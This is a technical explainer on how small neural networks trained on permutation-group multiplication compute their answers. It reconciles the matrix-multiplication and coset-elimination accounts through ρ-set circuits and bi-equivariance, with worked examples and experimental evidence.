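# A unified and partly verified explanation of neural networks trained on group multiplication

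## The task, the network and two rival explanations

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out the procedure it uses to reach its answers. Much of this research uses very small networks and mathematical tasks, because researchers know everything about such tasks in advance. In 2023 and 2024, two teams analyzed the same small network, trained on the same task, and reported different procedures.

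The task was multiplication in a finite group. In the main example, the network is given two rearrangements of five objects and has to output the rearrangement that results from carrying out one and then the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network turns both rearrangements into matrices and multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment and concluded that the network sorts rearrangements into classes called cosets, which it uses to rule out wrong answers.

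The disagreement is awkward because the network is small enough to examine almost completely. It has a single layer of 128 units and only 14,400 possible inputs. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) returned to the same setting to reconcile the two accounts. They explained the network using sets of vectors that the group only permutes, and tested this explanation by turning it into a guarantee of the network's accuracy. A later paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), studies the task for arbitrary finite groups.

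### Groups, cosets and representations

A group is a set of elements with a rule for multiplying any two of them. The rule must be associative, the set must contain an identity element e that changes nothing, and every element x must have an inverse x⁻¹ that undoes it. Permutations are the standard example. Three objects have six permutations, which form the group S3. One leaves everything in place, three swap a pair of objects, and two move all three objects in a cycle. The product xy here means "carry out x, then y", though some textbooks use the opposite order.

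The result of combining two permutations can depend on their order. Swapping 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 sends 1 to 3, but doing the swaps in the opposite order sends 1 to 2. Both teams worked mainly on S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects.

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. In S3, the permutations that leave object 1 in place are the identity and the swap of 2 and 3. They form a subgroup called the stabilizer of 1.

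Multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed element g gives a coset. If g is on the right, each product first leaves 1 in place and then applies g, so all the products send 1 to the same place. The right cosets of the stabilizer of 1 therefore sort the six permutations by where 1 goes: two send it to 1, two to 2 and two to 3. With g on the left, the cosets sort the permutations by which object ends up at 1. Either way, all the cosets are the same size, and each element of the group lies in exactly one. In S5 the stabilizer of 1 has 24 members, and its five right cosets are the classes "1 goes to 1" through "1 goes to 5".

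Two subgroups are conjugate if multiplying the first by some g on one side and by g⁻¹ on the other gives the second. Conjugating a stabilizer amounts to relabelling the objects, so the stabilizers of 1 and 5 are conjugate. Conjugate subgroups have a coset in common. For example, the permutations that send 1 to 5 are a right coset of the stabilizer of 1, since they agree on where 1 goes, and a left coset of the stabilizer of 5, since they agree on which object goes to 5. The algorithm that Stander and colleagues describe depends on these shared cosets.

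A representation ρ assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each group element g so that ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y). For permutations of three objects, the obvious choice is a 3×3 matrix of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row i and column j if the permutation sends i to j. These matrices all leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged. Splitting off that direction leaves a plane, on which 2×2 matrices represent the six permutations as the symmetries of an equilateral triangle: rotations through 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and three reflections.

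No line in that plane is mapped to itself by all six symmetries, so the 2×2 matrices do not split further. A representation that does not split is called an irreducible representation, or irrep. S3 has two other irreps, both one-dimensional. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every element. The sign irrep assigns +1 to the even permutations, those composed of an even number of swaps, and −1 to the odd ones.

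S5 has seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One of the four-dimensional ones, the standard irrep, comes from the 5×5 tables of zeros and ones in the same way as the triangle did, by splitting off the direction in which all five coordinates are equal.

### The task and the network

Each training example consists of two group elements x and y and the correct answer xy. S5 has 120 × 120 = 14,400 such pairs. All three teams trained their S5 networks on a sample equal to 40% of that number. Testing a network on pairs outside the sample shows whether it has learned the multiplication rule or only memorized examples. Each element is entered as a list of 120 numbers that are all 0 except for a single 1, so the input contains no information that the elements are permutations. Any group theory found inside the trained network must therefore have come from the multiplication table.

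The network looks up x in one table of vectors and y in another, multiplies each vector by a matrix, adds the results and passes them to the hidden layer. Between the tables and the matrices there is only linear arithmetic, so one can merge them. After this simplification each hidden unit, or neuron, amounts to three functions on the group, that is, three lists of 120 numbers. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, with the neuron's index left out, the network computes

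logit of z = bias(z) + sum over neurons of w_u(z) · ReLU[w_l(x) + w_r(y)]

Here z is a candidate answer, and its logit is the network's score for it. The network answers with the z that has the highest logit. The input weights w_l(x) and w_r(y) are the numbers that a neuron receives when the first (left) element is x and the second (right) element is y. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The output weight w_u(z) sets how strongly the neuron's activity raises or lowers the logit of z. The bias depends on z but not on the inputs.

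ReLU is the only part of this formula that combines x and y other than by addition. Without it, the logit of z would be the sum of a term depending on x and z, a term depending on y and z, and the bias. No choice of these terms solves the task, because the correct answer's logit, averaged over all input pairs, would equal the average logit of all candidates. This is because each x, paired with every possible y, makes every z the correct answer exactly once, and the same holds for each y. An explanation of the network therefore has to cover what the ReLU units do.

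Networks trained on this task show grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described in *Grokking*. A network that groks first fits its training examples perfectly but does badly on all others, then learns much later to answer those correctly too. Chughtai and colleagues trained for 250,000 passes through the data. Wu and colleagues needed only 25,000 after changing the optimizer, and noticed no significant difference in the resulting networks.

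### Multiplication by matrices

Chughtai and colleagues called their algorithm "group composition via representations". It exploits the defining property of a representation, which turns a product in the group into a product of matrices. For a given irrep ρ it has three steps:

1. Convert x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y). The input weights serve as a lookup table for the entries of these matrices.
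2. Multiply the matrices in the hidden layer, which gives ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy).
3. For each candidate z, multiply by ρ(z⁻¹) and take the trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The logit of z is the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹).

The last step picks out the correct answer because the trace is largest when z = xy. In that case, xyz⁻¹ is the identity element, its matrix is the identity matrix, and the trace equals the dimension d of the irrep. Every element of a finite group has some positive power equal to the identity, so the eigenvalues of its matrix are roots of unity, which are complex numbers of absolute value 1. The trace is the sum of d such numbers, so it cannot exceed d, and it equals d only if they are all 1, which makes the matrix the identity matrix.

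With the triangle irrep of S3, for example, the correct answer scores 2, while a wrong one scores 0 if xyz⁻¹ is a reflection and −1 if it is a rotation. In the standard irrep of S5, the trace is one less than the number of objects a permutation leaves in place, so the correct answer scores 4 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.

The winner is unique only if the irrep is faithful, meaning that different group elements have different matrices. The sign irrep is not faithful, so used alone it would give the same top score to 60 of the 120 candidates, those with the same parity as the true product. But a network can run the algorithm for several irreps in parallel and add up the logits. Each irrep gives the correct answer the highest score it can, so the correct answer also gets the highest possible total.

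Chughtai and colleagues found that the S5 network they examined most closely used two irreps. Seven neurons corresponded to the sign irrep, 119 to the standard irrep, and two were never active. Each active neuron's weights are linear combinations of the matrix entries of its irrep, which Wu and colleagues call irrep sparsity.

The algorithm generalises one that Neel Nanda and others had reported for a network that adds numbers modulo 113. That network used sines and cosines at a few frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues pointed out that these are the matrix entries of rotations, and that rotations are irreps of the group of numbers under modular addition.

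The network's output weights can do step 3. Once the entries of ρ(xy) are available in the hidden layer, the trace is a weighted sum of them, with the entries of ρ(z⁻¹) as the weights. Step 2 is harder because it requires multiplication. Each entry of the matrix product is a sum of terms in which a number that depends on x multiplies a number that depends on y. A neuron in this network only adds two such numbers and sets the result to zero if it is negative.

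For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues could show how the network gets round this. Write s for the sign of x and t for the sign of y, each +1 or −1. Then

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

Four neurons compute the four terms, and the output weights supply the minus signs. One term is always 2 and the others are 0. The nonzero term is one of the first two if s and t are equal, and one of the last two if they differ. This method depends on s and t having only two possible values. Chughtai and colleagues compared it to a logic gate (an exclusive "or") and did not regard it as multiplication of arbitrary numbers.

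For matrices, Chughtai and colleagues only conjectured that the network does something similar. They gave a recipe by which four ReLU units multiply two numbers when each is −1, 0 or 1. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices this way takes 64 multiplications of entries and so 256 units, more than twice the 119 neurons in the standard cluster. They supposed that networks use a more efficient scheme, but did not identify one. Their account also does not determine which linear combination of the sixteen matrix entries each neuron should carry, and Wu and colleagues say that the ReLU computation remained a black box.

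### Elimination by cosets

Stander and colleagues noticed that the input weights of a single neuron took only a handful of distinct values across the 120 permutations. Permutations that shared a value formed a coset of some subgroup. Wu and colleagues call this property coset concentration. It led Stander and colleagues to an algorithm in which each neuron tests whether the product xy belongs to a particular coset, and no neuron multiplies matrices.

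The two accounts agree on the sign neurons. The even permutations form a subgroup whose two cosets are the even and the odd permutations, and the parities of x and y determine the parity of xy. No other subgroup of S5 that would be useful to a neuron has this property. For instance, knowing where x sends object 1 does not tell us where xy sends it, because y may then move it anywhere. According to Stander and colleagues, the network solves this problem by using a pair of conjugate subgroups, one for each input.

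In their example, a neuron uses the stabilizer of 1 for the left input and the stabilizer of 5 for the right input, so its left weight depends only on where x sends 1 and its right weight only on which object y sends to 5.

| Object k | Left weight if x sends 1 to k | Right weight if y sends k to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

Suppose x sends 1 to 4, so the left weight is −2. If y sends 4 to 5, the right weight is 2, the sum is zero, and the product xy sends 1 to 5. If y sends some other object to 5, the right weight comes from a different row and the sum is not zero. The same holds for every row, so the two weights cancel exactly when xy sends 1 to 5. The permutations that send 1 to 5 form the coset that the two stabilizers have in common.

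Of the 25 combinations of a left and a right coset, five give a sum of zero, ten a positive sum and ten a negative one. ReLU makes the neuron inactive for negative sums as well as for zeros, so inactivity does not establish that the product sends 1 to 5, which is true in only a third of the inactive cases. An active neuron does show that the product does not send 1 to 5.

A second neuron, with the signs of all its input weights reversed, covers the ten combinations that the original neuron misses. Together the two neurons give the absolute value of the sum, which is zero when the product is in the coset and positive otherwise.

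The output weights then turn these tests into an answer. The example neuron's weights are lower on the 24 permutations that send 1 to 5 than on the other 96, so when the neuron is active, it lowers the scores of those 24 candidates relative to the rest. S5 has 25 such sets, one for each choice of a starting object i and a destination j. A hypothetical network could have a pair of neurons for every set.

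The correct answer xy belongs to five of the sets, and the neurons for those five are inactive, so nothing lowers its score. Any wrong candidate z sends at least two objects to different places than xy does. It therefore belongs to at least two sets that do not contain xy, and the neurons for those sets are active and lower its score. Stander and colleagues reported that the trained networks do almost exactly this. They also found neurons built on other subgroups of S5, often several kinds in one network, and held that the same construction works for every subgroup except the subgroup of even permutations, which can determine only the parity of the answer.

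Unlike the account of Chughtai and colleagues, this one specifies what the ReLU units do, but Wu and colleagues found it incomplete in three ways.

One concerns the input weights. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 cancel in the right places, but so would any five different numbers on the left with their negatives on the right. The choice affects how well the network performs. If two of the five numbers are close together, the sum is near zero for some products outside the coset, and the test barely distinguishes them from products inside it. Even with the example's evenly spaced values, the nonzero sums range in size from 2 to 8, so how much the neurons lower a wrong candidate's score depends on the particular x and y, even when the product is the same. Coset membership alone does not explain why the combined output of a network's many neurons should be reliable.

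The coset account constrains the output weights even less. Stander and colleagues require only that they be lower inside the coset than outside it, which leaves almost all of the 120 weights free. Wu and colleagues worked out additional conditions under which the coset account would guarantee perfect accuracy. Among other things, each neuron's output weight must take the same value on all permutations outside its coset, and the bias must be zero. The trained networks they examined do not come close to meeting these conditions.

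Finally, the coset account leaves out the bias, although the networks that Stander and colleagues trained have one. Wu and colleagues found that the bias is large in practice.

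## The new explanation: vectors that the group permutes

Chughtai and colleagues did not determine which linear combination of an irrep's matrix entries each neuron carries. Wu and colleagues found that each combination is built from a set of vectors that the irrep's matrices permute, and that this pattern also explains what the ReLU units contribute.

### Sets of vectors

The matrices of a d-dimensional irrep ρ act on vectors in d-dimensional space. A ρ-set is a finite set B of these vectors that every matrix ρ(g) permutes, so multiplying a vector in B by ρ(g) always gives a vector in B.

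The triangle irrep of S3 gives a simple example. The 3×3 permutation matrices rearrange the coordinate vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting 1/3 from every coordinate removes each vector's component along (1, 1, 1). This leaves b₁ = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and its counterparts b₂ and b₃. The three vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the six symmetries of the triangle permute them. Similarly, the standard irrep of S5 has a ρ-set of five vectors in four-dimensional space, with the same distance between any two.

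Four dimensions are hard to draw, so Wu and colleagues illustrated the idea with three-dimensional ρ-sets that they extracted from the weights of networks trained on other groups. The vectors were the corners of a tetrahedron for S4, the 24 permutations of four objects, and the corners of an icosahedron for A5, the 60 even permutations of five objects.

Every vector belongs to some ρ-set, because its images under all the matrices ρ(g) form one. In the standard irrep of S5, a vector chosen at random has 120 different images. The vector b₁ has only five, because the 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place also leave b₁ in place. Small sets like this one are useful because the network needs a neuron for every pair of vectors.

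### The neurons of a circuit

A ρ-set circuit is a group of neurons that share an irrep ρ, a ρ-set B and one further vector a. It has a neuron for each ordered pair (b, b′) of vectors in B, including the pairs in which b and b′ are the same. Up to scaling, the neuron's three weights are

w_l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a

w_r(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′

w_u(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′

where bᵀv is the dot product of b and v. In trained networks several neurons often share a pair, but their combined strength is the same for every pair, so they act as one. A set of five vectors needs at least 25 neurons. A network with 128 neurons has room for several circuits, and its logits are approximately the sum of their outputs.

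For the standard irrep of a group of permutations, the formulas become much simpler. Let bᵢ be the vector that comes from the i-th coordinate vector, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be the coordinates of a, which add up to zero. Suppose that x sends object i to k, and that y sends object m to j. The neuron for the pair (bᵢ, bⱼ) then computes

ReLU[aₖ − aₘ]

If k and m are the same object, xy sends i to j and the neuron is inactive. The neuron's output weight is 1 lower for candidates z that send i to j than for the others, so an active neuron lowers the scores of those candidates relative to the others, as in the coset account. The coset neuron described earlier, with weights from 4 to −4, is the neuron for (b₁, b₅) in a circuit with a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4).

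### Why only x⁻¹zy⁻¹ matters

Adding up the neurons gives the circuit's contribution to the logit of z:

−(sum over all b, b′ in B) bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′]

A change of variables simplifies this sum. It works because one can choose the matrices of an irrep so that the transpose of ρ(x) is ρ(x⁻¹).

1. Write c = ρ(x⁻¹)b and c′ = ρ(y)b′. Both vectors belong to B, because B is a ρ-set.
2. Inside the ReLU, bᵀρ(x)a equals cᵀa, and aᵀρ(y)b′ equals aᵀc′. The expression becomes ReLU[aᵀ(c − c′)], which no longer contains x or y.
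3. Outside the ReLU, substitute b = ρ(x)c and b′ = ρ(y⁻¹)c′. Then bᵀρ(z)b′ becomes cᵀρ(x⁻¹)ρ(z)ρ(y⁻¹)c′, which equals cᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′.
4. As (b, b′) runs through all the pairs, (c, c′) also runs through each pair exactly once, in a different order. The order does not affect the sum.

With g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, the logit is therefore

−(sum over all c, c′ in B) cᵀρ(g)c′ · ReLU[aᵀ(c − c′)]

The inputs and the candidate now appear only through g. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. The correct answer z = xy is the one candidate for which g is the identity element e.

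Step 2 requires every neuron in the circuit to have the same a. If a depended on the pair (b, b′), then after the renaming it would depend on ρ(x)c and ρ(y⁻¹)c′, which would bring x and y back into the ReLU. Step 4 requires all the pairs to be present with equal strength. If one were missing, its position in the renamed sum would depend on x and y. The derivation fails for some trained networks because they violate one of these conditions.

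S5 has 1,728,000 combinations of x, y and z, but only 120 possible values of g. Every input pair therefore produces the same 120 logits, and x and y determine only which candidate receives which logit. The correct answer always receives the same logit, so the margin is the same for every input pair. In a complete circuit, then, the variation in single neurons' activity has no effect on the margin, a question the coset account left open.

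Nothing in the network's architecture enforces this symmetry, so the network must learn it in training. Wu and colleagues offer a heuristic reason for this. A constant *a* makes the margin uniform, and Depen Morwani and others showed earlier that a solution with the largest possible margin must have a uniform margin.

### Why the correct answer wins

Bi-equivariance alone does not make the correct answer's logit the highest, but an informal argument suggests why it is. The sum has a minus sign in front, so a pair of vectors c and c′ lowers a candidate answer's logit when the dot product of c and ρ(g)c′ is large and the ReLU is active. For the correct answer, ρ(g) is the identity matrix, so the dot product is largest when c and c′ are the same vector. The ReLU gives zero for exactly those pairs, so they don't lower the correct answer's logit.

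Wu and colleagues turned this into a proof for certain irreps, namely those that remain when one takes a permutation representation and splits off only directions that the group leaves unchanged. In S5 these include the standard irrep and one of the five-dimensional irreps, which arises when S5 permutes six points. For the standard irrep, the logit becomes

constant − (sum over all objects i) ReLU[aᵢ − a₍g(i)₎]

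where g(i) is the object to which g sends i. Each term of the sum is a penalty, and penalties are never negative. If g is the identity, every object stays where it is and all the penalties are zero. No candidate can therefore score higher than the correct answer, whatever a is.

The lemma allows ties, but for the standard irrep they occur only when some coordinates of a are equal. The differences aᵢ − a₍g(i)₎ add up to zero because g only rearranges the coordinates, so if none of them is positive, they are all zero. Then g moves objects only between positions where a has equal coordinates. If all the coordinates are different, g must be the identity, which corresponds to the correct answer. If a₁ = a₂, the candidate for which g swaps objects 1 and 2 ties with the correct answer.

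By the same reasoning, the margin equals the smallest gap between two coordinates of a. Any wrong candidate has at least one positive difference, which is at least as large as this gap, and the candidate for which g swaps the two closest coordinates has a penalty of exactly this gap. For a vector a of given length, evenly spaced coordinates give the largest margin.

For other irreps there is no such proof. The logit is still a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), with weights that depend only on a and B. The circuit works if these weights define a flat boundary that separates the identity matrix from all the other matrices ρ(g). The trace provides such a boundary for every faithful irrep, but Wu and colleagues did not show that the formula for a ρ-set circuit always produces one.

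### An example with three objects

S3 is small enough to check by hand. Let a = (1, 0, −1), let x be the swap of 1 and 2, and let y be the swap of 2 and 3. The product of x and y sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2.

The circuit has nine neurons, one for each pair of objects (i, j). The neurons for (1, 2) and (2, 3) have activity 1, the neuron for (2, 2) has activity 2, and the other six are inactive. The constant in the logit is one third of the total activity, or 4/3. The logit for each candidate z is this constant minus the total activity of the neurons (i, j) for which z sends i to j.

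| Candidate z | Penalty | Logit | g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 2 (correct) | 0 | 4/3 | identity |
| swap of 1 and 2 | 1 | 1/3 | swap of 2 and 3 |
| swap of 2 and 3 | 1 | 1/3 | swap of 1 and 2 |
| swap of 1 and 3 | 2 | −2/3 | swap of 1 and 3 |
| identity | 2 | −2/3 | 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 2 |
| 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1 | 1 + 1 | −2/3 | 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1 |

The correct answer's margin is 1, the smallest gap between the coordinates of a. Other choices of x and y activate different neurons and change the first column, but the last two columns always contain the same six combinations. If a were (1, 1, −2), there would be a tie, because swapping its first two coordinates leaves it unchanged.

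### The sign circuit

The ρ-set of the sign irrep consists of 1 and −1. The general recipe gives one neuron for each pair, so it yields the four neurons that Chughtai and colleagues had described. Wu and colleagues found that two neurons are enough if the network also uses its bias.

Write r, s and t for the signs of z, x and y. The two neurons compute ReLU(s − t) and ReLU(t − s), and each has the output weight −r. The sum of the two ReLU terms is 0 if s and t are equal and 2 if they differ, which is the same as 1 − st. Together the neurons therefore contribute

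−r(1 − st) = rst − r

A bias equal to r, the sign of the candidate z, cancels the unwanted term and leaves rst, which is 1 if z has the same parity as xy and −1 otherwise. This product is also the sign of x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the sign circuit is bi-equivariant too.

Trained networks can mix this pair of neurons with the other pair, ReLU(s + t) and ReLU(−s − t), which leaves an unwanted term of the opposite sign. The bias then has to cancel the difference between the two. The explanation specifies the bias, which the coset account left out, as a multiple of the sign of z.

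The sign circuit complements a circuit for the standard irrep. In the example above, the two wrong answers with the highest logits are those for which g swaps two objects with neighbouring coordinates. A swap is an odd permutation, so the sign circuit lowers both of these logits. Adding the sign circuit at full strength raises the correct answer's logit to 7/3, while the highest logit among the wrong answers is then 1/3. This doubles the margin from 1 to 2.

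### How the authors found the structure

Wu and colleagues began by confirming irrep sparsity. The entries of an irrep's matrices, taken as functions on the group, span a space of possible weights, and the spaces of different irreps are orthogonal. They assigned a neuron to an irrep if that irrep's space accounted for nearly all of the variation in its weights, with 90% as an example of a threshold. Linear regression then gave three d×d matrices A, B and C for each neuron, such that

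w_l(x) ≈ trace of ρ(x)A, w_r(y) ≈ trace of ρ(y)B, w_u(z) ≈ trace of ρ(z)C

For the standard irrep of S5, each regression fits 16 unknown numbers to 120 weights. The rest of the work consisted of looking for patterns in these matrices.

By analogy with a known circuit for modular addition, the team guessed that C is a positive multiple of the product BA, and confirmed this in the data. They also found that all three matrices are approximately rank one, meaning that each is approximately a column vector times a row vector. The trace of ρ(x)A then simplifies to bᵀρ(x)a. When they compared the vectors, they found that the same a appears in A and B and is nearly constant across the neurons of an irrep.

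Only the vectors b and b′ remained. The k-means clustering algorithm sorted them into tight clusters. In the simplest cases, every cluster for b was paired with every cluster for b′, and all the pairs had the same total strength. In other cases, the clusters split into separate collections, each with its own circuit. The team also checked that every matrix ρ(x) maps each cluster centre approximately onto a cluster centre, as the definition of a ρ-set requires.

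*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* later supported part of this explanation with a theorem about a network whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. Under a simplified form of training from random initial weights, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irrep and its complex conjugate. The neuron's matrices have rank one, and the output matrix is a positive multiple of the product of the input matrices. The theorem does not imply that the vectors of different neurons cluster into a ρ-set. For commutative groups, where angles take the place of these vectors, the paper proves that the angles spread uniformly around the circle in a very wide network.

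The rank-one property is weaker than the claim about ρ-sets, although *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), which studies the multiplication of longer sequences of group elements, describes the two as essentially equivalent. The rank-one property gives a single neuron weights of the form bᵀρ(x)a, but the derivation of bi-equivariance also needs a shared vector a and a complete set of pairs from a ρ-set.

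### Evidence from the trained weights

To test the explanation directly, Wu and colleagues built an idealized model of each of 100 networks trained on S5. They automated the search for irreps, ρ-sets and vectors a, and replaced the trained weights with the weights given by the formulas.

One comparison measures how far the trained weights are from the idealized ones, relative to the size of the trained weights. A value of 0 means an exact match, and 1 means an error as large as the trained weights. The results range from roughly 0.0001 to 1, so the explanation describes some weights far better than others.

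The team also measured how close trained networks are to being bi-equivariant. For each group element z, they took all the input pairs whose product is z and calculated how much the logit of z varies between them, relative to its average. This variation is zero in an exactly bi-equivariant network. After comparing trained networks with idealized and randomly initialized ones, they concluded that the trained networks are approximately bi-equivariant. However, the measure covers only the logits of correct answers, so a low value is necessary for bi-equivariance but not sufficient.

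The most telling result comes from replacing all of a trained network's weights with idealized ones. The team measured cross-entropy loss, which is low when a network gives the correct answer a high probability. The trained networks had losses of around 0.03, compared with 4.79 for a network that gives all 120 candidates the same logit. The replacement lowered the loss further in every network in the comparison. If the explanation had missed something these networks depend on, the replacement would probably have raised the loss. The improvement suggests that the differences between the trained and idealized weights were mostly noise. But the comparison includes only networks in which the team had found a constant a and a complete set of pairs, so it does not show how often training produces such networks.

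## How it relates to the earlier explanations and to universality

Every network that Wu and colleagues examined shows both the irrep sparsity that Chughtai and colleagues observed and the coset concentration that Stander and colleagues observed. For a single neuron, the ρ-set explanation adds little to these two observations combined, but it newly explains how the neurons work together.

### Three properties of a neuron's weights

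Let f be any of a neuron's three weight functions. It is irrep-sparse if f(g) is the trace of ρ(g)A for one irrep ρ and a fixed matrix A. It is coset-concentrated if it is constant on the left or right cosets of some subgroup with more than one element. Wu and colleagues add a third property. The function f is a projected ρ-set if f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b, where b belongs to a ρ-set and some group element other than the identity leaves b unchanged.

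A projected ρ-set is irrep-sparse because f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g). It is also coset-concentrated because, if h fixes b, then f(gh) = aᵀρ(g)ρ(h)b = aᵀρ(g)b = f(g), so f is constant on the left cosets of the stabilizer of b.

In a neuron's left input weight, bᵀρ(x)a, the ρ-set vector b is to the left of ρ(x), so the weight is constant on right cosets of b's stabilizer. The stabilizers of b and b′ are conjugate if some group element maps one vector to the other. This accounts for the pairs of conjugate subgroups in the coset explanation.

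Wu and colleagues also argue the converse, that a function f is a projected ρ-set if it is irrep-sparse for the irrep ρ and constant on the left cosets of a subgroup H.

1. Take a space with one coordinate for each left coset. Multiplication by g permutes the cosets, so it acts on this space as a permutation matrix P(g).
2. Let u be the coordinate vector of H itself, and let v list the value of f on each coset. Then P(g)u is the coordinate vector of the coset gH, and f(g) = vᵀP(g)u.
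3. Split the space into pieces on which the group acts by irreps. This writes f as a sum with one term for each piece.
4. Terms that belong to different irreps are orthogonal. Since f uses only ρ, the terms of all other irreps vanish. What remains is aᵀρ(g)b, where a and b are the components of v and u in the piece for ρ.
5. The group permutes the coordinate vectors, so it also permutes their components in this piece. These components form a ρ-set, and every element of H leaves b in place.

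Step 4 works only if ρ occurs once among the pieces. The published proof assumes this, but it can be false when H is small. For example, one function counts how many of objects 3 and 4 a permutation leaves in place and subtracts 2/5. It is a combination of entries of the standard irrep, and swapping objects 1 and 2 beforehand does not change it, so it has both earlier properties. But its matrix A has rank two, so no single pair of vectors a and b can produce it. The gap matters little for the trained S5 networks, because a coset-concentrated function whose matrix has rank one is always a projected ρ-set, and the team found separately that these networks' matrices have approximately rank one.

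Neither earlier property implies the other. The trace of the standard irrep is irrep-sparse by definition, but it equals 4 only at the identity, so it is not constant on any subgroup with more than one element. Because every subgroup is one of its own cosets, the trace cannot be constant on each coset of such a subgroup.

Conversely, the function that is 1 on a subgroup and 0 elsewhere is constant on the subgroup's cosets but usually mixes several irreps. Stander and colleagues calculated the mixture for all 17 types of subgroup in S5 other than the trivial subgroup and S5 itself. Even after they subtracted the function's average, which removes the trivial irrep, only three types used a single irrep. For a subgroup of the ten symmetries of a pentagon, the two five-dimensional irreps contributed 45.5% each and the sign irrep contributed the rest.

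Yet neurons associated with this subgroup used only one of the five-dimensional irreps, and which one varied between training runs. Stander and colleagues had no explanation for this and concluded that the irreps were incidental to the algorithm. Conversely, the matrix account doesn't explain why the weights are constant on cosets.

The converse applies to each list of weights separately, so the earlier observations do not imply the relations between weights and between neurons that make a circuit bi-equivariant. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. After the first version of their paper, they changed the start of its title from "Unifying and Verifying" to "Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding", which fits these results better.

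### Evidence from the logits

Chughtai and colleagues supported the matrix account by comparing a network's logits with the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹) for all inputs and candidates. In their main S5 network, the correlation was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the others. The two traces together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only the part of the logits explained by these traces lowered the test loss by 70%. Removing the standard trace raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.23, which is worse than giving every candidate the same logit.

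The 84.8% figure was the highest among the four S5 networks of this kind in their appendix. The other three had 39%, 59% and 60%. An exact version of the matrix algorithm would reach 100%. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the shortfall to ReLU units, which can only approximate multiplication.

Stander and colleagues pointed out that a network can produce such correlations without multiplying matrices. For the standard irrep, the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹) is the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts the cosets shared by xy and z would therefore produce logits that correlate with the trace.

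The results of the logit experiments are also what one would expect from a ρ-set circuit, which never computes the trace. Take the five-vector circuit for the standard irrep with a = (2, 1, 0, −1, −2). Across the 120 values of x⁻¹zy⁻¹, its logits have a correlation of 0.73 with the trace, so the trace explains 53% of their variance. Keeping only the part of the logits explained by the trace doubles the margin from 1 to 2, which would lower the loss. Removing that part leaves some wrong candidates with higher logits than the correct answer. Imperfect multiplication is therefore not needed to explain the incomplete correlation.

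### Evidence from interventions

Stander and colleagues measured how much a neuron's weights vary within the cosets of the best-fitting subgroup, relative to their total variance. A value of 0 means the weights are constant on each coset. In 128 S5 networks and 100 networks trained on S6, the permutations of six objects, more than 99.2% of neurons had a value below 1. A value just below 1 still allows considerable variation within cosets, but the vast majority of these neurons had values below 0.000001. In the median S5 network, 24 of the 128 neurons had values of at least 0.00001, and removing them left the accuracy at 100%.

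These measurements establish the pattern in the weights. To test whether the networks use it as the coset account describes, the team altered the S5 networks and compared the effects with the account's predictions. For example, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should make a coset neuron's test more reliable, since negative sums would then also activate the neuron. Random noise with a positive average activates neurons that ought to be inactive, so it should do more harm than noise with a negative average.

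The predictions were correct, but Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. The size of a subgroup must divide the size of the group, and 53 is prime, so this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group. A network trained on it therefore cannot use the coset algorithm.

| Change to the network | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
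|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Exchange left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of the left inputs only | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 0.000002 | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with average +1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
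| Add noise with average −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

The modulo-53 networks had a higher loss before the interventions because they trained for fewer steps. Otherwise, the interventions had much the same effects in both groups, so they cannot distinguish the coset algorithm from at least one other algorithm. The results for S5 still match the coset account's predictions, but they support that account much less than they first seemed to.

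Stander and colleagues regarded the absolute-value result as especially hard for the matrix account to explain. Wu and colleagues explain it with the identity ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2. In a ρ-set circuit, the t/2 terms sum to zero across the neurons because the vectors of the ρ-set sum to zero. Only |t|/2 contributes, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value doubles the circuit's logits. Doubling the logits roughly squares a small loss, and the square of 0.071 is 0.005, close to the measured 0.0045. The identity also shows why reversing both inputs is harmless, since |t| = |−t|.

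### Do different networks learn the same thing?

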